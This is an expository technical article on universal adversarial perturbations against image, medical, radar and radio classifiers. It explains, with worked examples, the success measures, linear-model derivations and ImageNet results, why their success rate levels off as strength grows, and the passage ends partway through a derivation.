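# Why the success rate of universal adversarial perturbations levels off as they grow stronger, and the dominant-direction explanation

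## Universal perturbations and what it means for their success rate to level off

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of small changes that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer when added to almost any input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for classifiers of everyday photographs, and researchers have since computed them for medical scans, speech and radio signals. In many experiments, the share of inputs that change label rises quickly as the pattern gets stronger, then levels off below 100 percent. A common explanation, which builds on the geometry in that paper, is that the pattern exploits one dominant direction, or pushes inputs towards one dominant label, and that inputs that don't respond to this keep their labels even as the pattern gets stronger. Whether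 this explanation is right depends partly on how success is defined and how the strength is increased.

### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a row of numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, is a row of 268,203 numbers, or equivalently a single point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. For each label $c$ the classifier computes a raw score $f_c(x)$, the logit, and its output is the label with the highest one:

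$$k(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs at which they tie for the highest logit. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, each with a single label. The attacks discussed here move an input across a boundary without changing the classifier.

The older form of attack computes a separate perturbation for each input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) give the current standard formulation in *Adversarial Frontiers*. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $k$ output a wrong label, $k(x+r) \neq y$, while every entry of $x+r$ stays between 0 and 1, the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have. No formula gives this $r$ for a deep network, so attackers search for it step by step and start again for each new input.

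With a universal perturbation the attacker does the search once, on a sample of inputs, and afterwards only adds the result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it by two conditions on a single vector $v$:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

The first condition caps the size of $v$ at $\xi$. The second requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $v$ changes the predicted label of an input drawn at random from the population $\mu$. If $\delta = 0.2$, for example, $v$ must change the prediction on at least 80 percent of inputs. The definition does not fix $\delta$, so no particular success rate makes a perturbation universal. Success also doesn't depend on the true label, only on whether the new prediction differs from the old one.

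### Four measures of success

Researchers use at least four measures, and they do not always keep the names apart.

- The fooling rate is the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first prediction was right.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that have their true label after the attack. Some authors report one minus this accuracy as the success rate.
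- Success among correctly classified inputs leaves out everything the classifier got wrong to begin with. It is the share of the remaining inputs that the perturbation turns into errors.
- The targeted success rate is the share of all inputs that end up with one label chosen by the attacker, including those that had it already.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for the last three. To illustrate the differences, suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds, and an attacker adds one perturbation to ten pictures, hoping the classifier will label all ten "bird".

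| Picture | True label | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | bird |
| 2 | cat | cat | bird |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | bird |
| 5 | dog | dog | bird |
| 6 | dog | dog | cat |
| 7 | dog | cat | bird |
| 8 | bird | bird | bird |
| 9 | bird | bird | bird |
| 10 | bird | cat | bird |

Seven predictions change, so the fooling rate is 70 percent. Four pictures (3, 8, 9 and 10) are labeled correctly after the attack, so accuracy under attack is 40 percent and the error rate is 60 percent. The classifier labeled seven pictures correctly before the attack and gets four of those wrong afterwards, or 57 percent. It labels eight pictures "bird", so the targeted success rate is 80 percent. The fooling rate includes picture 10, where the perturbation corrected a mistake, and the targeted rate includes pictures 8 and 9, whose predictions did not change.

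Because of cases like 8 and 9, the targeted rate here is 20 percent even with no perturbation. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, report baselines of about 25 percent on retinal scans with four labels and about 50 percent on chest X-rays with two. A targeted rate of 60 percent would therefore be about 35 points above the baseline on the scans but only about 10 points above it on the X-rays.

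Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid the baseline by leaving out inputs whose true label is the target, which gives five out of seven, or 71 percent, in the invented case. Their results also show how measures with different denominators can mislead when compared. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten equally common classes, they report a targeted rate of 93.3 percent and an accuracy under attack of 15.4 percent. The two add up to more than 100 because pictures of the target class can count as correct in the accuracy but are left out of the targeted rate. If the test pictures were spread evenly over the classes, at least 9 of the 15.4 percentage points of accuracy must come from pictures of the target class, so the classifier resisted the attack even less than its accuracy suggests.

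Papers can use the same name for different measures. *SAIPAS* (2025), on target recognition in radar images, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate" but computes it over correctly classified inputs only, while they compute it over all inputs. On the ten pictures, the fooling rate is 57 percent by the *SAIPAS* definition and 70 percent by the original one.

### The size of a perturbation

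Most work measures size by one of two norms. For a perturbation with entries $v_1, \dots, v_d$,

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_d^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation $(3, -4, 0)$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4. A limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to each pixel value but lets all of them change at once. For example, shifting every one of the 268,203 values in the photograph above by 10 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 5,180. A limit on the $\ell_2$ norm caps the overall size of the perturbation, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

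Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used limits of 2,000 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$ on images whose average norms were about 50,000 and 250, so both limits were about 4 percent of the average norm. Hirano and colleagues state strength directly as this percentage, and 4 percent is an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,430 on their photographs of skin but about 600 on their retinal scans.

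Power is the natural measure of a perturbation's strength in radio. It is proportional to the squared $\ell_2$ norm, and *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing $\ell_2$. Doubling the norm quadruples the power. Plotting success rate against power instead of the norm therefore stretches the high-strength end of the graph, where the curve usually levels off, but doesn't change the success rates themselves.

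### Two ways to raise the strength

An experimenter can measure how success depends on strength in two ways. In a fixed-direction sweep, the experimenter computes a single perturbation and only rescales it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in their best-known graph, where they computed a perturbation under an $\ell_2$ limit of 2,000 and rescaled it to every other strength on the axis. In a re-optimised sweep, the experimenter runs the whole search again for each permitted strength.

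The two can behave quite differently. Write $F(v)$ for the fooling rate of $v$. A re-optimised sweep aims at

$$F^*(\xi) = \max_{\|v\|\leq\xi} F(v),$$

and this quantity cannot fall as $\xi$ grows. When the limit rises from 5 to 10, every perturbation of size 5 or less still satisfies it, so the attacker can always fall back on the old one. The argument needs no assumption about the classifier, and it works for the other measures of success too. It does not imply that $F^*$ ever reaches 100 percent.

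In a fixed-direction sweep, the experimenter replaces each perturbation with a longer one, so the earlier one is no longer available. Each input moves along a straight line, and if the boundaries bend, that line can leave the "cat" region, cross "dog" and re-enter "cat" further out. Such a picture counts as fooled at medium strength but not at high strength. If enough inputs behave this way, the fooling rate drops. A flat stretch in a fixed-direction sweep therefore applies only to that direction, and a different direction might fool more inputs at the same strength.

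A re-optimised sweep also has a weakness, because an experimenter never observes $F^*$, only the rate that some algorithm found. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) reports results for two algorithms against the same kind of radar classifier at five strengths from 0.01 to 0.05, with success defined as one minus accuracy. The first uses the fast gradient sign method, which takes one coarse step, and its success rates were 69, 89, 90, 90 and 90 percent. The second uses projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, and its rates were 57, 60, 70, 82 and 92 percent. Only the first curve has a clear plateau. Neither curve shows the best achievable rate at every strength, since the second is 20 points lower than the first at 0.03 and the first is 2 points lower than the second at 0.05.

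### The puzzle and five candidate causes

A plateau is a range of strengths over which making the perturbation stronger raises the success rate little or not at all. For per-input perturbations, a plateau that persists below 100 percent usually points to an error in the experiment. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises researchers to extend the strength axis until attacks succeed every time. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can turn the input into a genuine example of another class. Even an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is enough to turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

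This reasoning fails for a universal perturbation. Adding the same $v$ to two pictures does not change the difference between them, since $(x_1+v)-(x_2+v) = x_1-x_2$. The attacker has to move every input in the same way and cannot choose a separate destination for each, so a success rate of 100 percent is not guaranteed. This does not explain why the success rate levels off at about half the inputs in one experiment and above 90 percent in another. There are at least five possible causes.

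- The plateau could come from counting. If every perturbed input receives the same label, the inputs that had that label beforehand do not count as fooled. A perturbation that turned all ten pictures above into "bird" would have a targeted success rate of 100 percent and a fooling rate of 80. Something close to this happens even when the attacker names no target: Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, describe most images going to one dominant label.

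- Inputs could share some of their geometry but not all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the shortest ways to the decision boundary from many different images lie mostly within a small set of directions, so that one well-chosen vector carries many images across. They offered this as part of the reason why universal perturbations exist. To get a plateau out of it one has to add that the remaining inputs have their boundaries facing other ways, or too far off.

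- The perturbation's own features could dominate those of the input. According to *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), a network's response to a perturbed image correlates strongly with its response to the perturbation alone and only weakly with its response to the clean image. Sun and colleagues measured how evenly activity spreads over the neurons of each layer. In the deep layers it was abnormally concentrated for perturbed images, much as it was for the perturbation by itself. On this account the inputs left over at the plateau would be those whose own features still outweigh the added ones.

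- The search could be too weak. On AlexNet, an early image network, *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports a fooling rate of 84 percent for the original algorithm and 97 percent for its own. A plateau with this cause would rise when someone found a better algorithm.

- Limits on the input could absorb the extra strength. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a method that clips each perturbed image to the valid range before it enters the network. If pixel values stop at 255, a pixel at 250 gains only 5 from a perturbation of 10, and still only 5 from a perturbation of 100. The loss grows with strength and differs from picture to picture, so the change that actually arrives is no longer the same for all of them.

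Several of these can act together. For example, if a perturbation is so strong that clipping turns every pixel white, all inputs become the same image and the classifier gives them all the same label. Clipping then makes the fooling rate level off. Because fooling is counted as a change of label, the rate levels off at one minus the share of inputs that had this label before the attack.

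## A two-class linear classifier, where the plateau can be calculated

The simplest classifier with a plateau has two labels and a flat boundary between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, note that if the classes are balanced, a universal vector can fool only half of such a classifier's inputs, while a universal direction can fool all of them. A universal vector is the same $v$ added to every input, whereas a universal direction lets the attacker add $v$ to some inputs and $-v$ to others. They make this remark to justify the definition used in their first theorem, on flat boundaries, which counts an input as fooled if either sign changes its label. The remark also describes a plateau at 50 percent, in a case simple enough to calculate in full.

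### A worked example

A linear classifier with two labels computes a single score, $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, which is the difference between the two logits. It answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Let $w$ have length 1. Adding $v$ changes the score by $w\cdot v$, which is the same amount for every input. Any part of $v$ that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect, so the most effective perturbation of length $a$ is either $-aw$, which lowers every score by $a$, or $+aw$, which raises every score by $a$. If the attacker lowers the scores, an input changes label only if its score was between 0 and $a$:

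$$F(a) = \mathbb{P}\big(0 < s(x) < a\big).$$

Suppose that half the inputs belong to the positive class, with normally distributed scores of mean $+2$ and standard deviation 1, and the other half to the negative class, with mean $-2$ and the same spread. The classifier is then right about 97.7 percent of the time. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$,

$$F(a) = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(a-2)-\Phi(-2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\Phi(a+2)-\Phi(2)\big].$$

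The first bracket comes from the positive class. The second comes from the few members of the negative class that the classifier had misclassified as positive. In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) work out the same model for other means and spreads, but they count only inputs that the classifier originally got right.

| Strength $a$ | Fooling rate, scores lowered | Fooling rate, either sign allowed | Share labeled "negative" after lowering |
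|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 42.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The fooling rate in the second column rises steeply between 1 and 3 and is nearly flat after 4. It can never pass 50 percent, because only half the inputs start with a positive score. The bell curves determine how the rate approaches this ceiling but not where the ceiling is. At $a=4$ the shift equals the distance between the two class means. Shi and Ding point out that a shift of that size along the line joining the means turns one class's distribution into the other's, so no classifier could resist it. By then almost every input on the positive side has crossed the boundary, while the inputs on the negative side have moved further from it and continue to do so as the strength increases.

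Two of the candidate causes from the previous section, a weak search and differences in geometry between inputs, are absent here. The best perturbation at every length is $-aw$, so a fixed-direction sweep gives the same curve as a re-optimised one. The shortest path to the boundary runs along $w$ for every input, so this direction is as dominant as possible. The inputs that keep their labels also respond to it, but they would need a perturbation of the opposite sign to change label.

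The third column is also the success rate of per-input perturbations. Shi and Ding prove that for a linear classifier, any input that some perturbation of length $a$ can fool will also change label under $+aw$ or $-aw$. To fool every such input, an attacker needs to know only which side of the boundary each one is on. Because the sign that works depends on the side, a guarantee about directions is weaker than it appears when the attacker has to use a single vector. If a direction fools 90 percent of inputs with one sign or the other, the guarantee implies only that the better sign fools at least 45 percent.

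The targeted success rate, in the last column, goes to 100 percent on the same data because it equals the fooling rate plus the 50 percent of inputs that were already "negative". *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) also removes the plateau at one half, by computing the fooling rate only over inputs on the positive side. In this example, that gives the figures in the third column again. One of the paper's theorems concerns a positive region shaped like a ball, with inputs spread uniformly inside it. In 784 dimensions, the theorem's bound implies that a vector one fifth as long as the ball's radius, pointing in any direction, moves at least 98 percent of those inputs out of the ball. If the ball held half of all inputs and the other half stayed outside, the fooling rate as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it would be about 49 percent.

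### The inputs that keep their label

The calculation extends to any number of classes. An input either changes its label or keeps it, so

$$F(v) = 1 - \mathbb{P}\big(k(x+v)=k(x)\big) = 1 - \sum_c p_c\, r_c(v),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels $c$ before the attack, and $r_c(v)$ is the fraction of those that still have label $c$ afterwards. This is true of every classifier and every perturbation. To explain why the fooling rate stops at some level is to explain which inputs keep their labels.

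Now suppose that every perturbed input receives the same label $t$. Then $r_t = 1$, every other $r_c$ is zero, and the sum reduces to a single term:

$$F = 1 - p_t.$$

This is the one-label limit. With $K$ equally common labels it is $1 - 1/K$.

| Equally common labels | One-label limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 12 | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

If the labels are not equally common, the limit of the fooling rate depends on which label the perturbation produces. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that, for unperturbed photographs of skin lesions, the targeted success rate is about 10 percent for melanoma and about 65 percent for ordinary moles. These are the shares of images the classifier already assigns to each label, which can differ from the true shares if it makes many mistakes. An attacker who changed every prediction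 to "melanoma" would therefore have a fooling rate of about 90 percent, while one who changed every prediction to "mole" would have a fooling rate of only about 35 percent. Both would have a targeted success rate of 100 percent.

A perturbation can exceed the one-label limit if it sends different inputs to different labels. For example, a classifier on the number line might label inputs between 0 and 1 "positive", those between 1 and 2 "negative", and keep alternating in both directions. Adding 1 to every input fools all of them, even though there are only two labels. Adding 2 fools none, and adding 3 fools all of them. The fooling rate swings between 0 and 100 percent as the perturbation grows, so balanced classes are not enough to produce a plateau.

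A linear classifier cannot behave like this, however many classes it has. Its logits are $f_c(x) = w_c\cdot x + b_c$, and adding $v$ changes each of them by an amount $g_c = w_c\cdot v$ that doesn't depend on the input. Let $t$ be the label with the largest gain. If an input already had label $t$, its logit for $t$ was the largest, and no other logit gains more, so the input keeps its label. These inputs make up a fraction $p_t$ of the total, so the fooling rate cannot exceed $1-p_t$ at any strength. If the $K$ labels are equally common, no universal perturbation of a linear classifier can have a fooling rate above $1 - 1/K$, even if it spreads the inputs over several labels.

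Scaling $v$ up also never lowers a linear classifier's fooling rate. Suppose a picture has logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", and each unit of perturbation strength raises them by 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The classifier labels the picture "cat" up to a strength of 1, "dog" from 1 to 3, and "bird" from then on. Each new label's logit grows faster than the previous one's, so the label can't return to "cat". If one label $t$ has the fastest-growing logit, every input eventually receives that label, and the fooling rate reaches exactly $1-p_t$ and stays there.

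### Very strong perturbations in a neural network

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so this argument doesn't apply to them at moderate strengths. At very large strengths something similar does hold. The derivation below assumes a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and assumes that nothing clips or rescales the input first. For two layers of weights the logits are

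$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z),$$

where the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, the biases, are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies $\sigma(z)$ by the same number. It follows that

$$f(x+\alpha v) = \alpha\Big[\,W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1(v + x/\alpha) + b_1/\alpha\big) + b_2/\alpha\Big].$$

The factor $\alpha$ in front multiplies all logits equally, so it has no influence on which is highest. Inside the bracket the input appears only as $x/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input and the biases both shrink towards zero, and what remains is

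$$f^0(v) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v),$$

the logits that the same network without biases would give to the perturbation alone. Additional layers change nothing in the argument, since each bias ends up divided by $\alpha$. If one label $t$ has the highest logit in $f^0(v)$, with no tie, then every input receives label $t$ once $\alpha$ is large enough, and the fooling rate tends to $1-p_t$. For inputs below some fixed size, a single value of $\alpha$ is enough for all of them. The closer the second-highest logit is to the first, the larger that value has to be.

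The no-tie condition is necessary. If two labels tie for first place in the limit, the predicted label can still depend on the input, however strong the perturbation is. In the two-class example, a vector parallel to the boundary produces a tie and doesn't change the prediction at any length.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a related theorem about a single input multiplied by an ever larger number. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. Scaling the input moves it along a straight line, which can't return to a convex region it has left, so the input eventually stays in one region. There the logit with the steepest slope along the line becomes the largest. They show that for almost every direction the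 network's confidence in one label then tends to 100 percent, unless two labels have identical slopes in that region, which they consider hardly imaginable for a normally trained network. Because the theorem covers a single input, showing that many different inputs plus the same $v$ end at the same label also requires the step above in which $x/\alpha$ vanishes.

Experiments are consistent with the intermediate step, that a ReLU network without biases gives the same answer to an input at any positive scale. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) reports that lowering the contrast of test images did not change the accuracy of bias-free networks but generally made ordinary networks less accurate.

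Other activations give the same result. GELU, a smooth function common in current networks, differs from ReLU by less than 0.2 at every point, and that difference also disappears after division by $\alpha$. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small GELU network to reproduce $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3 and then gave it inputs of 200 and $-200$. It returned about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000, because far from its training data its output grew linearly in both directions, as a ReLU network's would. Sigmoid units level off at 0 and 1, so a strong perturbation pushes each first-layer unit that responds to it to one of those two values whatever the input, and the later layers then receive the same numbers every time.

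Some experiments on larger networks point in a similar direction, but they are limited evidence for a single label. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on eight datasets, the predictions of image and text networks moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. In the networks examined, the signal from unfamiliar inputs faded in the later layers, and the biases largely determined the output. For classifiers, the constant was close to the label frequencies in the training data. With balanced classes these frequencies are equal, so the small remaining signal can still decide which label comes first. The paper also lists adversarial inputs as an exception.

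The derivation gives the limit of the fooling rate as the perturbation grows, but the perturbation may have to be very large to reach that limit. At the common strength of 4 percent of the average image norm, an attacker would have to multiply the perturbation by 250 to make it ten times as long as the image. The curve can flatten much sooner, though. Shi and Ding illustrate their model with inputs of 361 entries, where random variation with a standard deviation of 1 per entry has a typical length of about 19. In the worked example above, the fooling rate is already within about one percentage point of its limit when the perturbation has a length of 4. The perturbation doesn't have to be longer than the rest of the input if the classifier's output depends mainly on the input's component in the perturbation's direction.

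### Clipping and power normalisation

Real systems usually process a perturbed input before classifying it, and two common steps can erase the original input without any help from the network. The first is clipping to the valid range. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the formula that Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give for each entry is

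$$\big[\mathrm{clip}(x+\eta\delta)\big]_i = \max\{0, \min\{255,\; x_i + \eta\delta_i\}\},$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed pattern and $\eta$ its strength. As $\eta$ grows, each entry with a positive $\delta_i$ ends at 255 and each entry with a negative $\delta_i$ ends at 0, whatever $x_i$ was. Two invented pictures of three pixels, with a pattern that raises the first and third pixel and lowers the second, become identical at a finite strength:

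| Strength | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (30, 120, 250) | (200, 10, 90) |
| 10 | (40, 110, 255) | (210, 0, 100) |
| 100 | (130, 20, 255) | (255, 0, 190) |
| 225 | (255, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 255) |

As the perturbation grows, clipping shrinks the difference between the two pictures until they are identical, and any classifier must then give them the same label. If no entry of the pattern is zero, every picture ends up as the same image, and the fooling rate again ends at one minus the share of pictures that already had the winning label. That label may differ from the one in the unclipped derivation, because clipping keeps the image within the valid range, which prevents it from getting as far from the training data as that derivation requires. Hein and colleagues make the same reservation about their theorem, which doesn't directly apply to images because pixel values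 are bounded.

Clipping also weakens the perturbation before that point. Rauber and Bethge give a fast way to choose $\eta$ so that the perturbation keeps its intended size after clipping, but their $\eta$ depends on the picture, so an attacker who used the method would no longer be adding the same vector to every input.

The second step is power normalisation, which matters most in radio. In wireless communication the absolute value of a signal generally matters less than its power relative to another signal, as Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, explain, and a receiver can therefore scale each incoming signal to the same average power before classifying it. For a signal of $d$ samples and an average power of 1, the classifier receives

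$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x+\alpha v}{\|x+\alpha v\|_2} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{d}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2} \qquad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty.$$

The original signal disappears from this expression too. If it is uncorrelated with the perturbation, it supplies half of the normalised power when the two are equally strong, about 9 percent when the perturbation has 10 times its power, and about 1 percent at 100 times. The derivation requires only that the logits vary continuously with the input and that one label has a strictly higher logit than all the others on the normalised perturbation, so it doesn't depend on ReLU activations.

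### Why the limit is too high for 1,000 classes

With one flat boundary and two equally common labels, even the best possible attack succeeds on at most 50 percent of inputs, so a plateau can occur without any special geometry. A measured plateau near the one-label limit is therefore poor evidence that some inputs have boundaries facing in unusual directions.

With 1,000 equally common labels, the same mechanism explains very little, because inputs that already had the dominant label can lower the fooling rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If all perturbed inputs end up with one of $m$ dominant labels, only inputs that already had one of those labels can keep theirs, so the fooling rate is at least $1 - m/1000$. With ten such labels, it would still be at least 99 percent.

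In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a fooling rate far below this, 84 percent, on ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. If the network's original predictions were spread about equally over the classes, the 16 percent of photographs that kept their labels must cover at least 160 classes. A dominant label may well have attracted most of the photographs whose labels changed, but almost all of the 16 percent kept some other label, and a full explanation has to account for why the perturbation didn't change them.

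## ImageNet classifiers in 2017: shared boundary directions and dominant labels

The ResNet-152 result comes from the experiments in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered universal perturbations. They used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Both parts of the usual explanation of the plateau, the shared directions and the dominant labels, also come from their paper, which appeared online in 2016 and at a computer vision conference in 2017.

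### The algorithm and its stopping rule

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and a sample of images, and goes through the sample one image at a time.

1. Add the current $v$ to the image $x_i$. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra push that takes the perturbed image over a decision boundary:
$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad k(x_i+v+r)\neq k(x_i).$$
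3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$. If the result exceeds the norm limit $\xi$, replace it with the nearest vector that satisfies the limit.
4. At the end of the sample, count the images whose label changes under $v$. Stop if their share has reached the target $1-\delta$, and otherwise go through the sample again.

Under an $\ell_2$ limit, step 3 shortens $v$ without changing its direction. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it cuts every entry larger than $\xi$ in magnitude back to $\pm\xi$, which usually changes the direction. Step 2 has no exact solution for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used their earlier method, DeepFool. It treats the nearby boundaries as flat, jumps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

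No step maximises the fooling rate directly. The push that fools one image can carry another back into its original region, and step 3 can undo part of the push from step 2. The algorithm returns one perturbation that meets the target, and processing the images in a different order generally gives a different one.

The stopping rule can itself produce a plateau. Suppose an experimenter sets a target success rate of 80 percent and repeats the search with higher and higher norm limits. Eventually the limit is loose enough that the search reaches 80 percent before step 3 ever shortens $v$. Raising the limit further changes nothing, because the search takes the same steps and returns the same vector. The success rate in the re-optimised sweep therefore stays flat at slightly above 80 percent, whatever the classifier's geometry.

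The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a common library of attacks and defences, stops either at the target or after a maximum number of iterations, so the final rate can depend on how long the search runs. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, a student replication, Waris Radji used a dataset with 20 classes, a sample of 1,000 images and a target of 80 percent, but the search reached only 56 percent on the sample. The perturbation fooled about 40 percent of the validation images. Radji attributes the shortfall to the small sample. That could explain the drop from 56 to 40 percent, but a small sample should make it easier to reach the target on the sample itself, so a weak search seems at least as likely a cause of the failure to reach 80 percent.

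### Fooling rates on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They attacked six image networks of the mid-2010s, and found these fooling rates on the validation set:

| Network | $\ell_2$ norm 2,000 | $\ell_\infty$ norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
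| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

They do not state the targets, so the table doesn't show whether a search stopped because it met its target or because further passes no longer helped. Later algorithms have reached higher rates on networks of this kind.

The success rates on the 10,000 sample images were close to those on the validation set, exceeding them by at most 2.4 percentage points. Overfitting to the sample therefore can't explain why some validation images kept their labels. Between 6 and 22 percent of the sample images also kept theirs, even though the algorithm had been adding to the perturbation specifically to change them.

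The two columns also rank the networks differently. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under the $\ell_2$ limit and one of the least vulnerable under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The $\ell_2$ perturbation left 9.7 percent of the validation images with their old label and the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation left 21.7 percent, so at least 12 percent of the images kept their label under the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation but not under the $\ell_2$ one. The $\ell_2$ perturbation therefore changed the labels of more than half of the images that the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation failed to change. VGG-16 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and a perturbation that changes each of them by 10 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the limit in the first column, so the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation did not fail simply because it was too short.

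### Fooling rate against norm

The paper's best-known graph shows how often perturbations fool CaffeNet as they are scaled from an $\ell_2$ norm of 0 to 10,000 without changing direction. At norm 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85 percent of the validation images, while random vectors did so on 10 percent. The graph also includes perturbations computed for a single image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet picture. According to a conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, none of these alternatives had a fooling rate above 45 percent at equal norm.

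The universal perturbation's curve rises steeply and then flattens. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no number for it above norm 2,000 and don't comment on the upper end. Most of the flattening occurs because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. The rate rises 85 percentage points over the first 2,000 units of norm and can rise at most 15 more over the next 8,000, so the average slope has to fall to less than a twentieth of what it was. The curve would flatten this way whether it was approaching 100 percent or would stop permanently at 90. The graph ends at one fifth of the average image norm, well short of the very strong perturbations for which the previous section derived a limit.

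### Evidence that boundaries share directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap between 85 and 10 percent geometrically. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $L$ has a component of only about $L/\sqrt d$ along any given direction, so it needs a length of about $\sqrt d\,\rho$ to cross a flat boundary at distance $\rho$. They estimate this length at roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet pictures, ten times the norm of the universal perturbation. They argue that if the boundaries near different pictures faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one.

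Their estimate also shows that boundaries need to agree only slightly. With 150,528 dimensions, a random-vector length of 20,000 corresponds to a boundary distance of about 50, a thousandth of the average image norm. A perturbation of length 2,000 crosses a flat boundary at that distance if its component along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, is at least 50. Its cosine with the normal must therefore be at least 0.025, which means an angle of at most 88.6 degrees. A universal perturbation can thus be almost perpendicular to the normals of most of the images it fools, as long as it has a small component in the right direction for each of them. A random vector's cosine with a normal is typically about 0.0026 in size and has the wrong sign half the time.

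To look for agreement directly, they computed the shortest label-changing perturbation $r(x)$ for each validation image. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it meets it. They scaled each one to length 1, giving unit normals $n_1,\dots,n_m$, and put these side by side as the columns of a matrix $N$. The singular value decomposition of $N$ yields a list of mutually perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in input space, each with a singular value

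$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_i (n_i\cdot u_j)^2}.$$

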